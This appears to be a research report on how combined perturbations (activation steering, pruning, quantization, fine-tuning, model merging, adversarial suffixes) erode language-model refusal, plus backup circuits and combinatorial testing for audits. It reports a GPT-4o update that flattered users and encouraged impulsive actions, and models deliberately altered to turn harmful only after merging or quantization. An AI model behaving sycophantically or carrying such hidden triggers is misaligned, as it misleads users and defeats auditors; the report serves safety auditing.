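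To test whether the refusal component causes the loss of safety or only correlates with it, Li and colleagues removed it from the steering vectors and steered the models again. In the five larger models, the average effect of steering on the success rate shrank by 11% to 25%, depending on the model and attack. For Qwen 14B under the dictated-opening attack, it fell from 20.6 points to 17.4. The refusal component therefore causes some of the effect, but most of the effect remained without it.

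Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may depend on several directions, or that later layers may rebuild the component the team removed. Vectors that oppose the refusal direction might also share some other feature that weakens safety, which would produce a strong correlation even if opposing the refusal direction caused only part of the effect. Xiong and colleagues note that the experiments in *The Rogue Scalpel* (2025) weakened safety even with random steering vectors. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost always nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, so overlap with it probably doesn't fully explain the effect.

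### A threshold model

A simple example shows how two perturbations that look harmless can produce a failure together. Suppose a language model gives each request a refusal score and refuses only if the score is above 2. One harmful request scores 5, and perturbations A and B each subtract 2.

| Perturbation | Score | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | refuses |
| A | 3 | refuses |
| B | 3 | refuses |
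| A and B | 1 | answers |

The effects of the two perturbations on the score are additive, so they don't interact there. The interaction appears because the auditor sees only whether the model refuses. After A alone, the model still refuses, but its margin above the threshold has fallen from 3 to 1.

Xiong and colleagues similarly describe refusal as a threshold on a score calculated from the activations, and steering as raising or lowering that score. In Llama-3, they found that steering moved the internal representations of many harmful requests towards those of harmless ones. In a two-dimensional projection of one late layer, compliance steering pushed 61% of harmful requests across the boundary. The model answered fewer than 40% of plain harmful requests under the same steering, so crossing the boundary in that projection doesn't guarantee an answer.

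Real requests would start with different scores. A request that starts between 2 and 4 fails under either perturbation, one that starts between 4 and 6 fails only under both, and one that starts above 6 does not fail even under both. So interactions are common only if many requests start between 4 and 6. This would explain why steering had so little effect on Qwen 14B on plain requests. Few of them would be close enough to the threshold for steering to change the outcome, but an attack would move many of them closer.

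The model also gives a reason to use the log-odds rule. If the starting scores follow a logistic distribution, which resembles a bell curve, then subtracting a fixed amount from every score adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of failure. For Llama-3 with compliance steering, this predicts a 97% success rate, which is close to but higher than the observed 93%. A partial overlap between the two perturbations would explain the difference.

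Repeating one kind of change can also use up a model's safety margin. In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) removed increasing shares of the weights from Google's Gemma-2 9B and tested it on questions to which the original model had never given a stereotyped answer. The model gave stereotyped answers to 1.3% of these questions with half its weights removed, and to 58.8% with 70% removed. The sudden rise looks like a threshold, but the model's general command of language had also deteriorated badly by then.

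The threshold model allows a perturbation to increase safety by adding to the score, as steering towards coordination with other AI systems did in Li and colleagues' audit. But it can't explain how two perturbations that each lower the score can leave the model safer together than either does alone, as can happen when a second disguise makes a request unreadable.

In Said and Sani's tests, switching to Hausa made Claude safer on some requests but less safe when a request mixed time frames. The additive model also can't explain this reversal, because it assumes that switching to Hausa always adds the same amount to the score.

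### Training changes that looked good separately

Developers also combine changes. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on April 25, changed the system prompt two days later to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

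OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made a model sycophantic. The company often tests many small training changes separately, then combines them in one model and evaluates it before launch. This update included changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that the combination may have caused the sycophancy. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes as a group weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

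This sounds like the threshold model, but OpenAI doesn't give sycophancy rates for models trained with each change alone. The new reward might have caused most of the problem by itself, especially because user ratings can favour agreeable answers. To show that the changes interacted, OpenAI would need to train those models and measure their sycophancy.

OpenAI tested the combined model before launch. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to approve the launch specifically measured sycophancy, the behaviour that had changed. Testing the right combination was therefore not enough to catch the problem. OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' concerns, later called this the wrong decision, and said it would add sycophancy tests to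 its launch process.

### Fine-tuning, compression and merging

Someone who downloads an open model may fine-tune it for a particular job, merge its weights with those of another model, and compress the result so it runs on cheaper hardware. Compression usually means quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, or pruning, which sets some weights to zero.

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, report results for all four conditions for pruning combined with a prompt attack. They removed half the weights from two Llama models and attacked them by adding a computer-generated suffix of characters to 100 harmful requests. The table shows success rates in per cent for the pruning method Wanda, which used general-purpose text to choose which weights to remove.

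| Model | Neither | Pruning alone | Suffix alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 1 | 4 | 1 | 13 |
| Llama-2 7B | 16 | 17 | 9 | 24 |

Both combinations count as synergy under all three rules. The Llama-2 result also doesn't fit the threshold model, because the suffix made the original model safer and the pruned model less safe. But the tests used only 100 requests, so neither result is conclusive. The prompt format may also have differed between the plain and suffix tests. In addition, the researchers counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a success, so nonsense from a damaged model could count as harmful.

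The results also depended on the pruning method. A simpler method, which removes the smallest weights, raised Llama-2's success rate on plain requests to 60%, and adding the suffix then lowered it to 35%. For Llama-3, using safety-related text instead of general text to choose which weights to remove reduced the combined rate from 13% to 4%.

The evidence on fine-tuning combined with quantization is less complete. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested quantization methods that also train the model on a small set of examples. The original Llama-2 7B answered 0.3% of harmful requests. After one such method reduced the weights to 4 bits, the rate was 18.5% with ten harmless training examples and 77.4% with ten harmful ones. At 8 bits, the rates were almost the same, 17.1% and 75.3%.

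The training examples clearly mattered more than the choice between 4 and 8 bits. But the main comparison changes precision and training data together, so it can't show whether quantization made the harmful examples more damaging. Testing that would require running the same training without quantization. Fine-tuning alone can do a lot of damage. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that training Llama-3.1 8B on ten harmful examples weakened its refusal-related activations and shifted their direction.

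Chen and colleagues also combined quantization with more random sampling. With that sampling, Llama-2's success rate was 29.8% before quantization to 4 bits and 42.4% afterwards. The original model's rate at ordinary settings was 0.3%. Judging whether the two changes interact would also require the quantized model's rate at ordinary settings.

Quantization doesn't always weaken safety. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) describes the findings for quantization after training as inconclusive, with some evidence that moderate quantization can make a model harder to jailbreak. The effect depends heavily on the quantization method. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) cites an audit in which refusal rates changed by up to 57 points in some compressed versions, but never by more than 3 in versions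 using one common 4-bit format. *Q-realign* (2026) uses the quantization step to restore safety that fine-tuning has damaged, so the two changes together leave the model safer than fine-tuning alone does.

If no single study has tested a model with neither perturbation, with each one alone, and with both together, it is hard to piece together that comparison from different studies. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) points out that researchers usually run each fine-tuning experiment only once, with one set of training settings.

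Ordinary merging appears less dangerous. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) tested all ten pairs from a pool of five specialised models and found that the merged models answered almost no harmful requests without an attack. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that three ordinary merges gave harmful answers to 1.9% to 24.0% of requests, about the same as the models that went into them. They also cite earlier work in which merging weakened safety by accident.

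A malicious developer can create a much stronger effect. Li, Zhang and colleagues altered pairs of models so that the danger would appear mainly after merging. The altered models gave harmful answers to between 3.1% and 29.0% of requests before merging, and to between 71.9% and 85.4% afterwards. The researchers describe the altered models as about as safe as the originals. This is true of the Mistral pair but not of the Llama-2 pair, whose rates rose from 3.1% and 8.1% to 26.3% and 29.0%. Careful testing of each Llama-2 model could therefore have raised suspicion before the merge. The experiments also did not include merging one altered model with one normal model, so they do not show whether both alterations are necessary.

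Compression can trigger a similar effect. Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024 that a developer can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision but badly once someone compresses it by quantization, a routine step that normally does much less harm. An auditor who tests only the full-precision model would miss the problem, so the audit needs to include the compressed versions that people will run.

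## Can a protective mechanism stay hidden until another one is disabled?

Parts of a language model can stand in for each other, so disabling one of them may change very little. Researchers have shown this in detail for simple tasks such as recalling a fact or working out who received a gift. There is much less evidence that this happens with safety behaviours. In one small model, disabling a single component left refusal almost intact, and disabling ten removed most of it. The experiment doesn't show whether any of the ten was a backup.

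### AND gates and OR gates

Most chatbots are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between words, and an MLP, a block of neurons that processes the information at each word. A circuit is the set of components that together produce a behaviour.

Suppose components A and B both feed into a model's decision to refuse. If they form an AND gate, the model refuses only when both work, so disabling either one stops the refusal. If they form an OR gate, either one is enough, so each is a backup for the other.

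*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) compares two ways of finding such components. Both copy activations from one run of the model into another, where the two runs use prompts that differ in one respect. For example, the clean prompt "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome", and the corrupted prompt "The Louvre is in" leads to "Paris".

Noising replaces a component's activations in the clean run with those from the corrupted run. If the model then stops answering "Rome", the component was necessary. Denoising restores a component's clean activations in the corrupted run, and the component was sufficient if the model answers "Rome" again. Each method misses gates that the other can detect.

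| | Noising A alone | Denoising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| AND gate | behaviour breaks, so the test finds A | B is still corrupted, so the test misses A |
| OR gate | B still works, so the test misses A | behaviour returns, so the test finds A |

To study refusal, a researcher could use a harmful request as the clean prompt and a similar harmless one as the corrupted prompt. Noising would show which components the model needs to refuse the harmful request, and denoising would show which ones can make it refuse the harmless request. Ordinary ablation, which replaces activations with zeros or averages, has the same weakness as noising because it also damages one part of a working run.

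Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, argue that most methods for finding circuits rely on noising and therefore miss parts of OR gates. Searching for the smallest circuit also drops one branch of an OR gate, because the other is enough to reproduce the behaviour. The resulting circuit is faithful, since it reproduces the behaviour by itself, but incomplete, since the model can still produce the behaviour after a researcher removes that circuit.

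One proposal is to run both noising and denoising and compare the results. Connections that only noising finds belong to AND gates, those that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find belong to "ADDER" gates, where each input contributes its own share. Every connection then needs two tests, which takes far less compute than testing combinations of connections.

The experiments tested GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, on three tasks: identifying the recipient of a gift, choosing a later year, and choosing between words like "herself" and "themselves". Removing the circuits found by the combined method harmed performance more than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone. In the gift task, OR gates almost always joined components that did the same job, as expected of backups.

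The sorting works only if the two searches return about the same number of connections. If noising returns many more, some ADDER connections will look like parts of AND gates. Chen, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits reproduce the models' behaviour no better than existing ones, so their contribution is mostly theoretical.

Denoising also misses a backup that is completely idle in the clean run, because it copies what a component did in that run, and copying no activity can't restore anything. In the simple OR gate, A and B both work all the time, but a backup may respond only after A fails. To find such a backup, a researcher has to disable A first.

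### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues described backup heads in GPT-2 small in 2022. Given the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary", and three attention heads help copy the name. When the researchers disabled these three heads, the backup heads did more of the copying.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of this circuit in logits, the raw scores that a model assigns to each possible next word. Disabling the three main heads reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the contribution of eight backup heads roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. Disabling the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, which counts as synergy if effects on the lead are expected to add up.

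In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a model with 7 billion weights as it recalled facts. When they disabled an attention layer, a later one could increase its contribution. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. Wang and colleagues had suspected that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. But this model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

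With 70% repair, a component that contributes 1 point to a score appears to contribute only 0.3. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a loss of this size is usually still visible, so partial repair makes a component look less important without hiding it completely. But an auditor who records only whether the model refused, and doesn't measure the score, could easily miss a small loss.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, disabled individual attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the right word's score but disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it more than made up for the lost contribution, and the model did better without the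 head.

Some of this repair occurs because the model rescales its activations to a standard size before choosing a word. Disabling a head tends to shrink the activations, so the rescaling enlarges whatever remains, including other components' support for the right word. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this effect. They also observed GPT-2's backup heads copying names in other kinds of text, so these heads do more than compensate for disabled ones. They warn that ablation can put a model into internal states that no input would produce, where its response may be an accident.

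### Does ablation create the appearance of repair?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that components that seem to switch on after an ablation were responding to the disabled component all along. Rushing and Nanda describe a simple case. An early component adds 1 point to a word's score, and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7, which leaves 0.3. Disabling the early component also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3, and the model seems to have repaired the other 0.7 even though it has no backup.

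An ordinary ablation compares only two states, so it can't show whether a later component switched on suddenly or changed in proportion to the lost signal. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal gradually. They asked models to judge pairs of statements that differed only in whether they were true. In each of four models, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the judgement.

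Suppose such a neuron has activation a on one statement and a′ on its partner. The midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and the difference is Δ = a′ − a. The researchers set the neuron's activation to

m − (λ/2)Δ

The dose, λ, is 1 in the normal run. At 0, the neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at −1 it has the value that belongs to the opposite statement. At each dose, the researchers measured how much each later component supported the correct judgement. A backup that switched on would stay flat and then jump. Instead, the results roughly followed straight lines:

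support = own + γλ

Here own and γ are fixed numbers for each component. If own is 0.5 and γ is −1, the component's support is −0.5 in the normal run, 0.5 at the midpoint and 1.5 at full reversal. A researcher who compared only the first two states would see the component switch from opposing the answer to supporting it, although it followed the same rule throughout. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative γ a counterweight.

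Across the four models, 68 of 81 later components had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses explained 65% to 91% of the variation in results at intermediate doses, depending on the model. In GPT-2's gift task, seven of the ten heads that the method could reach followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

The same calculation shows why "removing" a component can be misleading. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Setting it to 0 on the true statement gives a dose of −3, far beyond the value for a false statement. The ablation therefore pushes the model towards the wrong judgement, by an amount that differs from pair to pair.

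This critique changes the explanation of self-repair more than its consequences for an audit. A single ablation still understates a component's importance, whether the compensation switches on or varies linearly. The interaction in GPT-2 also still holds, because disabling the later heads as well did a lot of further harm. It would have done none if those heads had only stopped opposing the right name.

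The idea that models contain dedicated backups that do nothing until something else fails now has less support. Ahmad and colleagues studied only one true-or-false task, measured at a single word, and chose components linked to words for truth and falsehood, so such backups may still exist elsewhere. One way to check is to disable the suspected backup alone. This should change nothing if the backup is idle, but should strengthen the behaviour if the backup normally works against it.

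### Evidence from refusal

None of these self-repair experiments measured a safety behaviour. Frank (2026) comes closer in *How Alignment Routes* by disabling attention heads in Phi-4-mini, a small open model, and having people label its responses to requests from a safety test set.

| Heads disabled | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| none | 33 |
| one | 32 |
| five in one layer | 30 |
| seven in another layer | 30 |
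| ten across several layers | 8 |
| 26 in a mixed group across layers | 14 |

An auditor who disabled only one head, or only heads within one layer, would have seen almost no effect. An OR gate could explain this. The threshold model could also explain it, without any head being a backup for another, if losing a few heads reduced the safety margin but only losing the right ten eliminated it. To tell these explanations apart, Frank would need results for each of the ten heads alone and for smaller groups of them. Disabling 26 heads did less damage than disabling ten, so the number of heads isn't all that matters. In Gemma-2-2B, disabling a group of heads lowered refusals only from 30 to 29 out of 30.

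A model can also stop refusing without giving harmful answers. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that disabling any one of the 40 attention layers in Phi-3-medium, apart from the first, left refusal near its maximum. Broader ablation in a smaller model ended refusals, but the model then produced nonsense for both harmful and harmless requests. An ablation is evidence of a refusal circuit only if it makes the model give coherent harmful answers without similar damage to its other answers.

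A protection can also be hidden by a component that suppresses it, rather than by another protection. Disabling that component can reveal the protection. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes attention heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Disabling a small share of these heads reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 10%.

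### Thirty "safety-critical" components

Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, tried to locate refusal in LLaVA-v1.6-13B, which accepts images and text. They used patching to rank components by their influence on whether the model began to refuse or comply. They then pruned half the weights in the 30 highest-ranked components and tested the model on 420 harmful inputs. The table gives percentages of all responses.

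| Components pruned | Coherent refusals | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| none | 39.0 | 0.0 |
| 30 "safety-critical" | 32.5 | 2.1 |
| 30 random (average of ten trials) | 32.6 | 2.2 |
| the other 51 | 27.7 | 12.6 |
| whole model | 22.0 | 22.0 |

Pruning the supposedly safety-critical components damaged refusal no more than pruning random ones. Elluru and colleagues conclude that refusal is distributed across the model. It may also be redundant, with other components compensating for the damaged ones, but the result has other possible explanations. The 30 pruned components kept half their weights, and the pruning method tries to keep the most important ones, so the components may still have worked. The patching scores compared words such as "Sorry" and "Sure", which may be a poor guide to whether a full answer is a refusal. If the random sets were drawn from all 81 components, each would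 share about 11 members with the "safety-critical" set on average, which would make the two results more alike.

The table also allows a rough test of redundancy. Pruning the top 30 lowered refusals by 6.5 percentage points and pruning the other 51 lowered them by 11.3, a total of 17.8. Pruning the whole model lowered them by 17.0. If each set could compensate for the loss of the other, pruning both should have lowered refusals by more than 17.8 points. This is evidence against redundancy between the two sets, assuming the whole-model test pruned the same components, but there could still be backups within either set. The large share of incoherent answers also makes the whole-model figure hard to interpret.

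### A self-correction that appears only under steering

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found a corrective behaviour that ordinary testing would not reveal. They asked models to explain everyday subjects while steering their activations towards an unrelated topic. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain probability while steering it towards body positions. The model began writing about standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability, although the steering was still active.

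Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered trials, and in 3.8% the new attempt was better than the first. The four smaller models tested restarted successfully in less than 1% of trials. No restarts occurred in 7,892 trials without steering. Restarts were most common at intermediate steering strengths, since weak steering left little to correct and strong steering made the model incoherent.

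Off-topic text alone can trigger a restart, so the model may not need to detect the steering itself. An unsteered copy that received the off-topic text as the start of its own answer restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the matched comparison. The unsteered copy's corrections succeeded about 95% of the time, compared with about 50% under steering.

After correcting itself, the model seems to stay on topic partly because the earlier text is already on topic. McKenzie and colleagues compared steered continuations in 447 cases. The average relevance score was 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage of matching length, and 54.5 after the model had corrected itself. On-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction or from an internal mechanism.

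To look for such a mechanism, the researchers disabled 26 internal features associated with self-correction. Successful restarts fell from 3.8% to 2.8%, while disabling similar random features caused no reduction. On a separate set of questions, disabling the 26 features lowered the rate by 30% to 45%. The features' contribution appears only when steering is combined with disabling them, because an unsteered model had no restarts to lose and disabling them there would have had no visible effect on self-correction.

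McKenzie and colleagues also tried to strengthen the behaviour. When they told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, successful restarts rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. Training a smaller Llama model on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but its attempts were no more likely to succeed. An auditor who counted only restarts could mistake the increase for stronger protection.

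It isn't known whether the behaviour would prevent harm. Steering in these tests led to irrelevant answers, and the researchers left steering towards harmful content for future work. They also point out that the same resistance could interfere with steering meant to make a model safer.

### Finding backups without testing every pair

An auditor who disables one component at a time can overlook both a backup and the component it backs up. The direct remedy is to disable every pair, which takes n(n − 1)/2 runs for n components. Qwen3-8B, another model in Frank's study, has 1,152 attention heads, so testing every pair of heads would take 662,976 runs, compared with 1,152 for single ablations. Each run must also cover enough prompts to measure the behaviour.

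Disabling components in pairs may not be enough either. GPT-2 uses three main attention heads for the gift task, so disabling one of them and one backup leaves the other two main heads active.

Gong and colleagues propose a cheaper method, conditional co-ablation. The researcher first disables a known primary set, S, and then tests every other component again. Each component, u, receives a score:

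score of u = (effect of disabling u when S is already disabled) − (effect of disabling u in the intact model)

A component scores about zero if it is irrelevant or equally important with and without S, because disabling it has about the same effect in both conditions. A backup scores highly because disabling it has a larger effect once S is disabled. The method needs two runs per component plus two shared reference runs, or 2,002 runs for 1,000 components.

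In GPT-2's gift task, the method ranked a known backup head above another head about 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model and 50% for chance. Disabling other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave only 40%, so the result depended on disabling the right set. When Gong and colleagues prevented the model from rescaling its activations after the heads were disabled, the method's score rose from 94% to 98%, which rules out rescaling as the source of the signal. The list still contained false positives, since only eight of the 141 candidates were known backups.

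The method has worked less clearly elsewhere. Gong and colleagues compared its scores with a separate measure of repair in 12 tests across four kinds of circuit. The two measures agreed in direction in 11 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Gong and colleagues did not test refusal or any other safety behaviour.

An auditor would also need to know a primary set before starting. For refusal in Phi-4-mini, Frank's ten heads would be a natural choice. The auditor could disable them and then test each remaining head on the requests that the model still refused. Any backups found this way would be backups for those ten heads, and a different primary set could have different backups.

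## How many tests does it take to cover every small combination?

Testing every pair of attention heads takes hundreds of thousands of runs because each run disables only two heads. Software testers need fewer runs because each test changes many conditions and so covers many pairs. Ten on-off conditions have 1,024 possible combinations, but six tests can cover every pair of conditions, and 12 can cover every group of three. Whether that is enough depends on how many conditions must combine to cause a failure, and the best evidence on this comes from ordinary software.

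### How many conditions software failures need

In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) analysed 329 error reports from the development of a NASA system for managing scientific data. They counted how many conditions had to hold together to trigger each fault, and compared the results with earlier studies of recalled medical devices, the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) collected the figures in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*. The table gives the percentage of failures that needed no more than the stated number of conditions.

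| Conditions | Medical devices | NASA database | Browser | Server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 68 | 29 | 42 |
| 2 | 97 | 93 | 76 | 70 |
| 3 | 99 | 98 | 95 | 89 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 96 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 96 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Most failures need one or two conditions, and progressively fewer need three or more, a pattern Kuhn, Kacker and Lei call the interaction rule. No failure in their collection needed more than six conditions. Kuhn (2016), in *Combinatorial Methods in Software Testing*, added several more systems, including the MySQL database, and again found no failure that needed more than six.

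The most complicated medical failure needed four conditions. *Combinatorial Software Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2009) describes a pump that failed only when it had given a demand dose, 31 days had elapsed, the pump time was unchanged and the battery was charged. Tests covering every pair of settings would probably have missed this failure, because they would have combined all four conditions only by chance. In an early AI system, the planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, tests of all pairs detected more than 80% of the bugs in two categories of planning error but only about half of the engine and interface bugs.

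One possible reason for the rule is the way programmers write decisions. A program might check whether pressure is below 10 and, if it is, check whether volume is above 300. If the faulty code comes after the second check, the failure needs exactly two conditions. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei counted the variables in 7,685 such decisions in aircraft software. About 74% used one variable, 94% used at most two, and 19 decisions used more than six.

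Most of the recorded failures needed more conditions than a typical decision does. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei suggest that testing and everyday use expose the simple faults first, leaving the more complicated ones. Network security software fits this explanation. Only 17% of its failures needed a single condition, and Kuhn estimates in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* that hundreds of millions of people use the software. An auditor who examines a model after its developer has red-teamed it might likewise expect the remaining failures to need more conditions. But the medical devices had some of the simplest failures, even though they were already on the market.

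The rule also describes only failures that someone noticed and understood. If a failure occurred only when seven settings each had one particular value out of ten, it would appear in one out of ten million random configurations, and users might never report it. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices, only 109 had enough information for the researchers to count the conditions. Some counts for the browser and server may be too high, because the researchers assumed a condition was necessary when the reports left this unclear.

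Testers must also reduce each input to a few values. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei give the example of a door-entry rule that checks whether the time is between 9 am and 5 pm. A day has 1,440 minutes, but they test only eight values: the two ends of the day, and the minute before, at and after each boundary. This is reasonable because the specification treats 10:20 and 14:33 identically. But the tests would miss a programming error that affected only 14:33. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes testing all four-way to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", but warns that this can't guarantee finding every defect.

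### Covering arrays

In a covering array of strength *t*, every possible combination of values for any *t* conditions appears in at least one test. Four tests are enough for three on-off conditions, A, B and C, when *t* = 2. In the table, 1 means on and 0 means off, and the last three columns give the setting of each pair.

| Test (ABC) | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
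| 011 | 01 | 01 | 11 |
| 101 | 10 | 11 | 01 |
| 110 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

These tests cover all four settings of every pair of conditions, so they would reveal any failure that needs only two of the conditions. Testing all combinations would take eight tests. Changing one condition at a time also takes four tests (000, 100, 010 and 001) but finds less than the covering array, because it never switches on two conditions together. The covering array still misses a failure that needs A, B and C all to be on, because 111 isn't among its tests.

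With *k* conditions that each have *v* values, the number of settings to cover is

C(k,t) × v^t, where C(k,t) = k! / (t!(k − t)!)

C(k,t) is the number of ways to choose *t* conditions, and v^t is the number of ways to set them. Multiplying the two gives the total number of settings to cover, which is 3 × 4 = 12 for the pairs above. Each test covers one setting for every group of *t* conditions, or C(k,t) settings, so complete coverage takes at least v^t tests. The four tests above achieve this minimum, but larger arrays usually can't, because some tests unavoidably repeat settings that others already cover.

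The number of tests needed grows slowly as conditions are added. For ten on-off conditions, six tests can cover every on-off combination of any two. In the first test, every condition is off. There are ten ways to choose three of the remaining five tests, so each condition can be on in a different set of three. Any two of these sets share at least one test, where both conditions are on. Because the sets differ, each condition is also on in a test where the other is off. The same method covers every pair of 462 conditions in 12 tests.

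Covering groups of three takes more tests. Ten on-off conditions form 120 groups of three, each with eight settings, for a total of 960 settings to cover. The formula gives a minimum of eight tests. NIST's standard example uses 13, but 12 are enough. Shifting the row 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 1 0 one place at a time produces 11 tests, and the twelfth has every condition off. This design covers every group of three among 11 conditions, so one column can be dropped when there are only ten.

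Kuhn, Kacker and Lei report that for a control panel with 34 switches, which has about 17 billion full combinations, 33 tests cover every combination of settings for any three switches and 85 cover every combination for any four. In general, the number of tests grows roughly in proportion to v^t × log k, where k is the number of conditions, v is the number of values each can take, and t is the size of the groups covered. Adding values or covering larger groups therefore increases the number of tests much more than adding conditions does. For nine smartphone settings with three to five values each, the number of tests rises from 29 for pairs to 137, 625, 2,532 and 9,168 for groups of three, four, five and six. Testing all combinations would take 172,800.

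Testers therefore have to choose *t*. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei suggest starting with pairs, raising *t* until the tests find no new errors, and then optionally going one step further. In one of Kuhn's later examples, NIST had 36,626 tests of how browsers handle events such as mouse clicks. Arrays for pairs and for groups of three each produced 27 failures. An array for groups of four produced all 72 failures with 1,818 tests. A tester who skipped the optional step would have stopped at groups of three and missed 45 of them.

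Random testing is a simpler alternative and covers most small combinations in a few tests. Thirteen random tests of ten on-off conditions would cover, on average, about 82% of the possible settings of three conditions. Covering the last few takes many more tests. With ten conditions of four values each, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei needed 151 tests to cover every combination of values for any three conditions, while random generation needed more than 900.

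Covering arrays can find only slightly more failures than random tests. Kuhn describes a search for deadlocks, where traffic stops completely, in a network simulator with more than 31 million configurations. A covering array of 752 tests found 14 deadlocks, and the same number of random tests found 10 to 13 on average. At the random tests' rate, more than 1% of configurations deadlock, so deadlocks weren't especially rare. A smaller array of 28 tests, which covered every pair, found none.

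### Building an array

Finding the smallest array is computationally hard, so practical tools use greedy methods, which take the best option at each step without revising earlier choices. IPOG, the algorithm behind NIST's free tool ACTS, adds one condition at a time.

To cover pairs, IPOG starts with every setting of A and B: 00, 01, 10 and 11. It then adds C to each test in turn, choosing the value that covers the most new pairs. The first test becomes 000. The second becomes 011, because setting C to 1 covers two new pairs and setting it to 0 covers only one. The last two become 101 and 110 in the same way, which gives the array in the table.

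If the tester adds a fourth condition, the four existing tests can't cover everything. IPOG fills in the new column as well as it can, then adds two tests for the two settings still missing, for a total of six. Five would have been enough: one with everything off, and four that each have exactly one condition off. IPOG's greedy method uses one more test than necessary here, but it is fast. For an aircraft collision-avoidance program with 12 inputs, Kuhn reports that IPOG took about 65 seconds to produce 10,941 tests covering every group of six. Two of the other tools he compared took more than a day.

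Some combinations are impossible. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei give the example of an application that must run on several operating systems and browsers, where Internet Explorer isn't available on Linux. Deleting the impossible tests would also remove the other pairs those tests cover, such as Linux with a particular network protocol. ACTS instead accepts a list of forbidden combinations and builds the array without them. In this example, the number of tests fell from ten to nine.

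An ordinary covering array also ignores the order in which things happen. A sequence covering array is a set of tests in which every group of *t* events occurs in every order, possibly with other events in between. Two tests are always enough for pairs, because the second can run the same events in reverse. With ten events, 14 tests cover every order of every group of three, whereas testing every order of all ten would take 3,628,800. NIST developed these arrays for a system in which operators had to connect several devices to a laptop, and some connection orders might make it fail.

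Some faults depend on the order in which combinations of settings occur. In *Ordered t-way Combinations for Testing State-based Systems*, Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2023) discuss the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. One fault occurred when an operator selected X-rays by mistake, switched to electrons and started the beam within about eight seconds. Testing each combination of settings separately could not reveal this fault.

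They prove that running a covering array twice in a row covers every ordered pair of combinations, because every test in the first run comes before every test in the second. If one combination must come immediately after the other, the tester needs a longer sequence, which takes 37 tests for an array of six. They acknowledge that they designed their Therac-25 tests already knowing the fault. The method could still suit conversations with a chatbot, where an early message may change how the model responds to a later one.

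### Measuring the coverage of existing tests

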